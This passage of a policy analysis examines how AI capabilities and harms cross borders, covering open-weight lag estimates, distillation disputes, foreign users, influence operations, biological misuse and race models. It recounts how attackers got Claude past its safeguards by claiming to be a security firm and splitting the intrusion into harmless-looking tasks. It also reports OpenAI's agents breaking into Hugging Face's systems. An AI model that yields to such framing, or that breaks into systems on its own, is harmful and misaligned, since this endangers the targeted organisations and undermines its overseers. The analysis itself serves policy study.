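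The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model on cyber tasks at its release, but significantly weaker than the best closed American models. The newest estimate, published in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* on 16 October 2026, puts GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on cyber tasks. This doesn't show that the gap has grown since AISI's study, because AISI and Epoch used different tests.

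### When a dangerous ability would become openly available

Suppose that on 1 December 2026 a closed model becomes the first able to break into a well-defended hospital network without human help. The table shows when an open-weight model could do the same, depending on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones.

| Basis for the lag | Lag | Openly available |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, overall ability, October 2025 | 3 months | 1 March 2027 |
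| Epoch AI, overall ability, May 2026, and AISI's shortest cyber lag | 4 months | 1 April 2027 |
| AISI's longest cyber lag, and the upper end of Epoch AI's October 2026 range | 7 months | 1 July 2027 |
| Time from GPT-4 to Llama 3.1 405B, the open model that matched it | 16 months | 1 April 2028 |

The last row comes from an earlier period. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an analysis of WeirdML benchmark results, found that open models took more than a year to match GPT-4's ability.

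These dates assume that past lags predict future ones. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes how long ago the frontier passed the follower's current level from how long the follower will need to reach the current frontier. Most published lags measure the first, but someone preparing for an attack needs to know the second. Suppose open models score 100, closed models score 104, and both gain a point a month, so closed models passed 100 four months ago. If closed models now jump 8 points to 112, the published lag is still four months, but open models will need twelve months to reach 112.

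Something like this may have happened in April 2026, when two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen. AISI cautions that its results don't predict whether open models will make the same jumps. In May, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber abilities. According to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Moonshot released Kimi K3 ten weeks later, and it rivalled leading American models on important benchmarks; however, a model can match another on those benchmarks and still be worse at hacking.

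Benchmark scores also imperfectly measure what a model can do outside the test. Developers can tune a model to public tests, even unintentionally. *How far behind are open models* compared public benchmarks with private ones, which developers can't tune their models to, and found that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. On that basis, Epoch's four-month gap could be nearly eight months. However, the private results may overstate the gap, because testers often ran the open models through outside hosting companies, some of which may run them badly.

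A model can be dangerous without being near the frontier. In October 2026, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 per attack.

The dates depend on companies continuing to publish weights. Meta, once a prominent advocate of open release, kept the weights of Muse Spark closed in April 2026, while China's Baidu had moved toward open release after DeepSeek released R1. If the leading open developers stopped publishing, several countries might have a dangerous ability that no openly available model had.

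### The disputes over distillation in 2026

For much of 2026, American developers and officials accused Chinese companies of distilling American models without permission. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these exchanges, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and it says the companies gained access through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. It attributed the traffic to the three companies with "high confidence" based on network addresses and technical data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

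In June Anthropic accused Alibaba of a still larger distillation campaign. Alibaba had not replied when the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, reported the accusation in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). In a September advisory, three US agencies, including the National Security Agency and the FBI, named six Chinese companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies called distillation the core of how these companies build models and said it was done "likely with Chinese government awareness", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

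None of the six replied to requests for comment on the advisory. Chen and Li (2026) reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless, described distillation as a common technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures. The ministry had said in July that many American companies had distilled Chinese models.

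At the end of September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of distilling its models (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). OpenAI said it had found a network of over 15,000 users, linked part of it to people associated with Moonshot, and shut the network down by 28 July, according to Hindustan Times' *Chinese AI giants DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*. In October, *The Information* cited anonymous sources in reporting that DeepSeek and Moonshot had trained their newest models on outputs from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. No public technical records confirm that report, and Moonshot has previously denied developing its models through distillation, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*.

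People connected with Chinese developers probably collected a lot of output from American models, since Anthropic and OpenAI both describe it in detail. But both companies compete with the developers they accuse, and neither has published logs that outsiders could check.

How much the copying helped is less clear. Epoch estimates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude, or about 7,700 per exchange. At that length, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would contain only about 1.2 billion tokens, less than the 4 billion used to distil R1. DeepSeek may have collected more from other developers, but the Claude data is unlikely to explain most of its progress. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers said there was no evidence for American officials' claim that Moonshot had built Kimi K3 through theft. Interconnects, a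 newsletter on AI models, argued that distillation had contributed to K3 "at most to a relatively small degree".

The American companies' loss resembles a breach of contract more than a theft. They still have their models, and their complaint is that customers broke the terms of service and became cheaper competitors. The charge of a double standard has some merit, because the same companies are widely accused of training on others' work without permission, as Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* points out. Anthropic raises a separate concern about safety, arguing that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, which could put people in any country at risk.

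### What slows the spread

Closed weights prevent direct copying, and developers can make distillation harder by watching for it. In October 2026 Anthropic said that new safeguards had cut the data harvested from Claude by 90 to 99 per cent. Outsiders can't verify that figure. The sources behind the Astra report said the restrictions had pushed Chinese developers towards OpenAI instead, so one company's defences may mainly shift copying to another.

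Developers could also keep their best models from foreigners altogether. The US government temporarily blocked foreign access to some of Anthropic's models through export controls, according to a *Financial Times* report that Chen and Li summarize. Blocking access also denies foreigners the models' benefits, including in countries that have nothing to do with distillation.

It is hard to judge from outside how well an AI developer protects its model weights from theft. A lack of known thefts doesn't prove that its defences work. A 2024 RAND study listed 38 ways to steal a developer's weights, from bribing staff to exploiting software flaws, and concluded that protecting them from the most capable states would take much more investment.

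The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and there is good evidence that the restrictions matter. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (the company behind Z.ai) combined. Zhipu's chief executive has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

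Chinese companies can get around American export controls on AI chips by renting chips abroad or buying smuggled ones. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. In December 2025, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. Epoch AI has estimated that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, so the controls have at most kept Chinese developers from catching up.

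Anthropic argues that Chinese progress is not evidence against export controls, because much of it came from distillation, which itself requires chips to do at scale. Just Security likewise argues that China's efficiency gains did not come from engineering alone. Both could be right, but the argument is hard to test because a supporter of controls can take slow Chinese progress as proof that the controls work and fast progress as proof of copying. A better test would be whether Chinese models fall further behind after American developers cut off most distillation.

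A shortage of skilled researchers seems to be a weaker barrier. A 2025 study from Stanford's Hoover Institution found that more than half of DeepSeek's researchers had trained and worked only in China. Still, junior researchers earn about twice as much at OpenAI and Anthropic as at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for living costs, and most Chinese researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

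### What other countries gain

Useful abilities spread by the same routes. By October 2024, more than two million people in 190 countries had used AlphaFold 2, according to the committee that awarded its creators a Nobel Prize. Scientists use its predictions of protein structures to study diseases and design drugs. Researchers in Switzerland built Meditron, a set of medical models, from Meta's open-weight Llama 2. A Singaporean programme adapted open models to Southeast Asian languages that large developers had neglected.

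Open weights have advantages over a cheap subscription. A hospital can run a model on its own computers without sending patient records abroad, and no foreign company can alter the model or shut it off. AISI also points out that some safety research needs access to weights. A Mozilla executive told Axios that, for routine work, some models can cost up to 50 times less than frontier ones. This matters most in poorer countries, which fall much further behind in the IMF's modelling if their access to AI is limited.

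Defenders use open models too. The AI company Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, a critic named Papadatos calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and hospitals can't adapt that quickly. Delangue's argument is stronger for defenders who can install fixes automatically than for those who depend on old equipment and a small staff.

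### Whether the developer's country answers for foreign misuse

When a criminal in one country uses an open-weight model from a second country to lock a hospital's records in a third, the criminal is mainly to blame, but the developer's country could have prevented the model's release. The hospital's country had no practical way to refuse the release, because blocking downloads at home does not stop attackers abroad.

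A country's responsibility for the release of an open model depends on what it knew and what the release added. If equally capable open models already existed, the release probably added little harm. If another developer would have published a similar model four months later, the release mostly brought the harm forward. If the model caused $50 million of extra damage abroad each month, the release would account for about $200 million, since later losses would have happened anyway. But every developer can claim that someone else was about to publish, so this argument is convincing only when the other model is nearly ready.

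International law gives partial guidance on whether a state is responsible for harm that an AI model published from its territory causes abroad. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for damage to British warships from mines in its waters, because Albania must have known about the mines and gave no warning. The court said that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used against the rights of other states. It is unsettled whether this rule covers publishing a model, and most models, unlike mines, have many beneficial uses. The case for holding a state responsible is much stronger if tests have shown that a model can carry out serious attacks and the government lets the company publish it anyway.

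When AI capabilities spread through distillation or theft, part of the responsibility shifts away from the country that developed the model. If a Chinese company copies an American model and publishes the result, then of the two governments, only China's could have stopped the release. The United States would be responsible mainly for failing to take reasonable precautions, much as a laboratory is responsible for leaving a dangerous virus in an unlocked freezer. Precautions can also harm foreign customers. The September advisory suggested that developers secretly give altered answers to suspected distillers, and a customer wrongly suspected would get worse answers without knowing why.

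The leading developers will usually discover a dangerous ability months before falling costs let others afford it. Pilz and colleagues recommend that governments make these developers test for such abilities and share what they find, so that others can prepare defences in the meantime. A country that learned of a serious threat this way would struggle to justify warning only its own hospitals, since warning foreign ones too would take little effort.

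## Foreign users and misuse across borders

Most people who use AI rely on models that stay on the developer's servers, often in another country. When someone in Nairobi asks ChatGPT a question, her phone sends the text to a data centre that may be thousands of kilometres away, and the reply comes back within seconds. The developer doesn't need to ship anything to Kenya or open an office there. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) therefore describes online access as contributing to an immediate global impact.

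### How many users live abroad

OpenAI had 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, according to OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). The United States had 341.8 million residents in July 2025, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *U.S. Population Growth Slows Due to Historic Decline in Net International Migration* (2026). Even if every resident, babies included, used OpenAI's products each week, about seven in ten users would live elsewhere:

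(1,200 − 341.8) / 1,200 = 71.5 per cent

The true foreign share is probably higher. If half of Americans were weekly users, the foreign share would be about 86 per cent. Some people may have several accounts, but Americans could be a majority only if duplicates made up more than 40 per cent of the total.

Direct figures on foreign users are patchy. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) ranks countries by messages per person but doesn't give the number of users in each. According to TechRepublic's *India Hits 100M Weekly ChatGPT Users, Becoming OpenAI’s Second-Largest Market*, India had 100 million of ChatGPT's about 800 million weekly users in early 2026, more than any other country except the United States. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* gives an average of 185.6 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search features in the European Union for the six months to September 2026, though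 OpenAI warns against using this figure for other purposes. Anthropic put the American share of Claude use at 21.6 per cent in September 2025. That is a share of activity rather than of people, but it also suggests that most demand is foreign.

### People who choose the service

Users accept some risk when they sign up. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash can be expected to know that the answer may be wrong, at least if the service warns her. But she hasn't accepted the risk of a fault that the developer found in testing and did not disclose.

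If an AI model gives a foreign user bad medical advice, the harm occurs where she lives, and her own country's doctors have to treat her. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* gives the example of a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American developer's model. If the chatbot gives out false health information, the local company's liability is fairly clear, but the paper describes the American developer's liability as unsettled.

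Some users become emotionally dependent on a chatbot. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15 per cent of its weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. At that rate, 1.8 million of 1.2 billion users would show these signs, at least 1.3 million of them outside the United States. When OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model in August 2025, many users complained that they had lost a companion, and the company soon restored it for paying customers. Organizations can become dependent too. If a foreign hospital builds its record-keeping around an American model, the US government could cut off its access, as it temporarily did to some of Anthropic's foreign customers.

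A chatbot can also harm someone who has never used it. ChatGPT falsely implicated Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, in a foreign bribery scandal that he had helped to expose. Hood considered suing OpenAI for defamation, but the claim did not proceed. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* points out that it raised the questions of which country's courts should hear such a case and which country's law should apply. Australia's High Court had ruled in 2002 that people can sue over online material in the place where others read it. But a 2010 American law bars American courts from enforcing foreign defamation judgments that don't meet American free-speech standards, so Hood might have won in Australia and still had trouble collecting damages.

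### Cyberattacks that people direct

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying campaign that used its own model, and it disclosed the campaign that November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The company attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to try to break into about 30 large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Some of the attempts succeeded, according to The Hacker News (2025). AFP's *Anthropic says Chinese state hackers deployed AI for autonomous attacks* (2025) reports that the targets were in several countries, though Anthropic did not publish a list of them.

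The attackers told Claude that it was working for a security firm testing its clients' defences. They also split the operation into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Claude then looked for weaknesses in the targets' networks, wrote code to exploit them and sorted the stolen data, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. Claude sometimes produced made-up results, such as passwords that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its output.

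Anthropic's account of the attackers' methods is fairly credible because the company could see their conversations with Claude. Its attribution of the attacks to the Chinese state is harder to assess because it published few technical traces that outsiders could check.

If the attribution is right, China bears the main responsibility. People directed this campaign, unlike the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Anthropic's refusal to sell Claude in China did not stop the attackers from using it. Anthropic hosted the model, so it could close their accounts and look for similar activity elsewhere. The victims' governments did not have this control over Claude.

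### Influence operations and persuasion

A foreign government that wants to sway an election needs convincing writing in the voters' language, and AI can produce much of it. Trager and colleagues point out that AI-generated propaganda can target people in any country. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had disrupted five covert influence operations from Russia, China, Iran and Israel. The operations had used its models for tasks such as writing comments and translating articles, but OpenAI found no sign that this had meaningfully increased their audience.

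A conversation may change more minds than a post. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled people in four experiments involving 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants. The research came mainly from the University of Oxford and AISI. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, then rated it again. Conversations in the first experiment typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

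| Human persuaders | Their effect compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Many later returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have said in their place. In a comparison within each experiment, AI's lead fell from 6.0 points before the coaching to 4.1 after it.

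AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can provide. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation strongly predicted how persuasive it was, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. Participants mostly couldn't tell true claims from false ones, which would help anyone spreading disinformation.

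In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence compared with the control group, more than three times the 6.6 pence increase achieved by professional canvassers.

These effects mostly faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants in the first three experiments five to ten months later, AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. An influence operation would therefore work best if it reached people repeatedly or shortly before a vote.

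A foreign operation would also have to get people to talk to its chatbot. The participants in the experiments had signed up for a paid study, whereas most people ignore political messages from strangers. Ten million 14-minute conversations would take human staff about 2.3 million hours, or a year of full-time work for roughly 1,300 people. AI could remove most of that labour cost, but the operation would still need ten million willing listeners and enough accounts to reach them. The experiments show that AI can be very persuasive once a conversation starts, but they don't show that a foreign operation could change an election. If one did, the elected government's decisions would also affect people who had never spoken to the chatbot.

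### Biological misuse

An epidemic can cross borders wherever it starts. When the World Health Organization called COVID-19 a pandemic in March 2020, about ten weeks after the first reports from China, 114 countries had cases. If a new disease killed the same proportion of people everywhere, a country with 5 per cent of the world's population would suffer 5 per cent of the deaths. An attacker might also live outside the country that developed the AI, and Trager and colleagues warn that someone could release a biological agent far from where AI helped to design it.

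It is uncertain how much AI helps untrained people do dangerous laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked without guidance on tasks that modelled parts of making a virus. About half could use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the rest could use only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The difference was not statistically significant.

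The trial does not rule out a substantial benefit. So few people in either group succeeded that it had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. People with AI also got further through most of the intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They caution against treating the trial as a worst-case estimate, because models and people's skill in using them are both changing.

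Developers have been more cautious about their own models. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, one of the models in the trial, with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. That November, Anthropic reported that participants in a planning exercise scored substantially higher with Claude Opus 4.5 than with earlier models, though their plans still contained critical errors.

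These judgments are compatible with the trial's results, because a better-written plan may not help someone who can't carry it out. The developers were also asking whether they could rule out a serious danger, while the trial measured the average benefit to novices. Even a small increase in risk matters when the harm is this large. If a model added a 1 in 10,000 chance of an epidemic that killed seven million people, the expected toll would be 700 deaths, nearly all of them outside the developer's country.

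### National blocks and regional limits

A government can try to block access to a hosted model from within its borders. In March 2023 Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, citing problems with the legal basis for the processing and the lack of age checks. OpenAI blocked access from Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after adding privacy notices, an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data for training.

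The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that Italian programmers' output on GitHub, a site for sharing code, fell by about half in the first two working days of the block and then recovered. Use of tools for evading blocks also rose. Italy could evidently tolerate a short interruption in 2023, but a long one would be harder for a country whose hospitals and companies had come to rely on the service.

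Several governments restricted DeepSeek's chatbot in early 2025. Italy ordered a block after the companies behind the chatbot claimed that they didn't operate there and weren't subject to European law. South Korea suspended new downloads for about two months, and Australia and Taiwan banned the chatbot from government devices. These measures kept some data from reaching DeepSeek's servers, but people could still download its open-weight models and run them on their own computers.

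Governments can also let a service in on certain conditions. In August 2026 the European Commission classed ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online services. OpenAI has to comply with the law's strictest rules by January 2027, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. These rules require it to assess and reduce risks such as illegal content (Schumacher, 2026, *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules*). The EU can bargain hard because few companies would willingly give up so many users. A small country that made the same demands might lose the service.

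Developers also impose their own limits, and can refuse network addresses, phone numbers or payment cards from particular countries. In 2024 OpenAI tightened its blocking of connections from China and other places it doesn't serve, and in 2025 Anthropic extended its restrictions to companies based elsewhere whose majority owners are in unsupported regions such as China. Users can evade many of these checks by going through a reseller or hiding their location. The limits may keep out ordinary customers more effectively than they keep out a well-funded intelligence service.

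### When a receiving country becomes responsible

A government that allows a foreign chatbot takes on some responsibility for known risks to the chatbot's users, such as occasional bad advice. It doesn't take on responsibility for faults that the developer concealed, or for risks that it could avoid only by giving up a service its economy needs. Similarly, a regulator that approves an imported drug knowing its side effects shares responsibility for them. But if the manufacturer hid a study showing that the drug damages the heart, the manufacturer bears most of the responsibility for that damage.

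If Australia had decided to allow ChatGPT, Hood would still have had a complaint against OpenAI, because he never consented to the harm. He would also have had a complaint against his own government if it could have required the company to correct false claims about people and chose not to.

This reasoning supports local control over much of what happens to users. Countries can reasonably disagree about whether a chatbot should offer therapy or talk to children, and each can enforce its choice fairly well on companies that want to do business there. The developer's country still has a duty to stop companies from deceiving foreigners, as it does with exported food or cars.

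A government has much less control over attacks from abroad than over its own residents' use of a foreign model. Suppose Portugal blocks an American model, and a criminal in a third country uses that model to break into a Portuguese hospital. The criminal's messages to the model travel between his computer and the developer's servers, so they never reach the Portuguese block. Only the attack reaches the hospital, and it arrives as ordinary internet traffic. The block may even make the hospital less safe if it prevents the staff from using the model to find and fix security flaws.

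Allowing the model in Portugal therefore does not make Portugal responsible for the attack. Portugal should still protect its hospitals and help investigate, but only the developer and its government can cut off the criminal's access to the hosted model. He may then switch to another service or an open-weight model, but that doesn't excuse the developer or its government from taking reasonable precautions.

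The precautions also reduce foreign users' privacy. To find attackers, a developer has to monitor conversations, and most of the people it monitors may live abroad and have done nothing wrong. They are affected by how long the developer keeps their conversations and when it shares them with its government.

Countries that cannot block an attack can try to influence the rules where the model is developed. Trager and colleagues propose that an international body certify whether each country's regulation of AI meets agreed standards. Members could then refuse imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries. A country that wants access to foreign markets would therefore have a reason to control misuse by its developers' customers. The scheme would require governments to agree on the standards and trace the AI used in a product's supply chain. It might do little to restrain a government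 that sponsors the attacks.

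## Pressure on other countries to keep pace

A country's AI programme can put people abroad at risk even if no foreigner uses it and no part of it leaves the country. Suppose country A announces that AI will run its air defences. Officials in country B read the announcement, notice A hiring engineers and see a new data centre in satellite photographs. They fear their own missiles will become useless, so they order a similar system and cut its testing from twelve months to six. If B's system then mistakes an airliner for a bomber and shoots it down, A's programme will have helped cause the deaths.

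Country B can't use border controls to keep out the pressure to match country A's AI programme. It could ignore the programme, but it would then have to accept the danger it fears. Country A can ease the pressure by explaining what its system does or by accepting limits that country B can check.

### A model of two countries racing

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this pressure, in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

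A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, it values that at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. At an enmity of 0, it doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose A's capability is 0.7, B's is 0.5, their enmity is 0.5, and each knows the other's capability. If A chooses a safety level of 0.6, B can win with any level below 0.4, because it has to make up a gap of 0.2. B then compares two options:

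- If B lets A win, A succeeds with probability 0.6, and B values that success at 0.5. B can expect 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3.
- If B cuts its safety to just under 0.4, it wins and can expect almost 0.4.

B does better by cutting corners, so A can't keep its safety level at 0.6 and still win. A has to lower it until B has nothing to gain by undercutting. That happens at 0.4, where B can expect 0.2 from letting A win and no more than 0.2 from beating it. A stops there and wins, with a 60 per cent chance of disaster.

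In general, when the countries know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level is the gap divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1:

s_leader = (c_A − c_B) / e

| Gap | Enmity | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 20% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 75% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 20% |

B loses in every row, and any disaster comes from A's AI. B affects the outcome only because A knows what B would do if A were more careful. With no rival, A would choose total safety and the risk would be zero.

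### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average risk when a team's capability can fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ. The larger μ is, the more skill matters compared with cutting corners. Setting μ at 2 and enmity at 1 in their formulas gives these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
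| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous, because a team's precautions matter only if it wins. In the first row, a team that cuts its safety level by 0.1 gains about 5 percentage points in its chance of winning, however many rivals it has. The cut also makes its AI 10 points more likely to cause a disaster if the team wins. With two teams, each wins half the time, so the extra risk is 5 points overall, which cancels the gain. With five teams, each wins a fifth of the time, so the extra risk is only 2 points and the gain outweighs it.

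There is an exception when skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own capability. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

More surprisingly, knowing about capabilities can increase the risk. A country that sees a rival just behind it knows that a small cut in safety could decide the race, while a country that knows nobody's capability can't tell whether cutting safety would help. This is a problem for arms control, which usually tries to build trust through mutual inspections. But Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy can make agreements harder to reach, and in their model lower enmity never raises the risk. If inspections halved the enmity between two teams that know everyone's capability, the risk in the table would fall from 42 to 23 per cent.

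The model is better evidence about what makes a race more dangerous than about how dangerous any real race is, so these percentages are not forecasts. It assumes that one winner takes everything, that precautions always slow developers down, and that nobody can sign an agreement. In practice, a developer that sells software to hospitals may gain customers by being careful.

### Countries that are behind

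A country that is behind may also take the first risk. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, models two states that can use a new technology now or wait until they know how to make it safer. If they are only moderately hostile, or one is far behind, the laggard doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up. If they are very hostile and the laggard is fairly close, it uses the technology early, gambling that it can take the lead. In that case, catching up lowers the risk to both, because the laggard no longer needs to gamble.

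Export controls on AI chips may make both a country and its rival safer if they leave the rival far behind, but may make both less safe if they leave it close behind and frightened. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, which seems closer to the second case, though the danger also depends on how hostile the two governments are.

Stafford and his co-authors also find that safety research can partly defeat its own purpose. A state might use a modest system with a 2 per cent chance of disaster because a more powerful one has a 20 per cent chance. If researchers cut the powerful system's risk to 10 per cent, and the state finds that acceptable and switches, the chance of disaster rises from 2 to 10 per cent. Further improvements would bring it down again.

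*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which the players race however large the shared catastrophe is. As a simplified illustration, suppose that whoever deploys an AI system creates a 10 per cent chance of a disaster that costs each country $10 trillion, and that winning is worth $500 billion more than losing. If country A is sure that country B will deploy anyway, A faces an expected loss of $1 trillion whether it races or not, so it may as well try for the $500 billion. A disaster ten times larger would not change A's choice, because A faces the same risk either way.

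The conclusion depends on A being certain that B will go ahead whatever A does. If A's restraint might persuade B to hold back too, A has a chance of avoiding the $1 trillion loss. Even if A gains nothing else from waiting, it should wait when that chance is above 50 per cent. For the disaster ten times larger, a chance above 5 per cent is enough. So the size of the danger does matter to countries that think they can influence each other.

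### Signs of pressure on companies and governments

In February 2026, Anthropic's safety policy moved closer to the behavior the model describes. Earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. The new version makes a pause depend on whether Anthropic has a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The argument may be right, but Anthropic also has a financial reason to make it, since it would lose money by stopping.

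That September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the first of these on its own. The Indian news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman promised OpenAI would match that commitment, and that Elon Musk posted "Dario is right". A company can admit evaluators alone more easily than it can slow down alone, so these commitments fit the idea that competition limits what each company will do by itself. But it is easy to agree with an essay. According to the Indian outlet ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed to Meta's own delay of a model over safety and security concerns. His example suggests that a company can sometimes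 wait without its rivals' agreement.

President Trump refused to slow AI development. In September he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported. At a summit in Shenzhen in November he opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Fear of China may not be his only reason, since his government also objects to much regulation that has nothing to do with China.

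Members of both parties in Congress have used the comparison with China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes a House Republican saying "we are in an arms race with China for artificial intelligence", the Democratic senator Maria Cantwell saying "we want to win against China", and Altman asking the Senate for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". These statements show that politicians and executives find the argument useful, but they don't show how many laws it has stopped.

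In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML, asked the EU to delay parts of its AI Act by two years, arguing that the rules threatened Europe's ability to compete. A law that took effect in July 2026 postponed duties on many high-risk systems, such as hiring software, from August 2026 to December 2027. It gave AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, until August 2028. The technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were also late, so competition can't explain the whole delay. To the extent that competition does explain it, American and Chinese progress has left job applicants in the EU with less protection than the EU had promised.

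Governments also respond by trying to build their own AI industries. Frazier (2025), in *The Dangers of AI Sovereignty*, describes a US rule issued at the start of 2025 that divided other countries into three groups. Eighteen could buy American AI chips more or less freely, most of the rest faced limits, and about 25 could buy almost none. The Trump administration rescinded the rule that May, but buyers had seen how easily Washington could cut them off. France used its AI summit that February to promote the developer Mistral, and other governments have begun to seek domestic control over chips, data and energy. Each can call its programme defensive, but its neighbours may see a threat and start their own. Frazier warns that this may lead to the hostile competition every country wanted to avoid.

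### Competition between companies and between states

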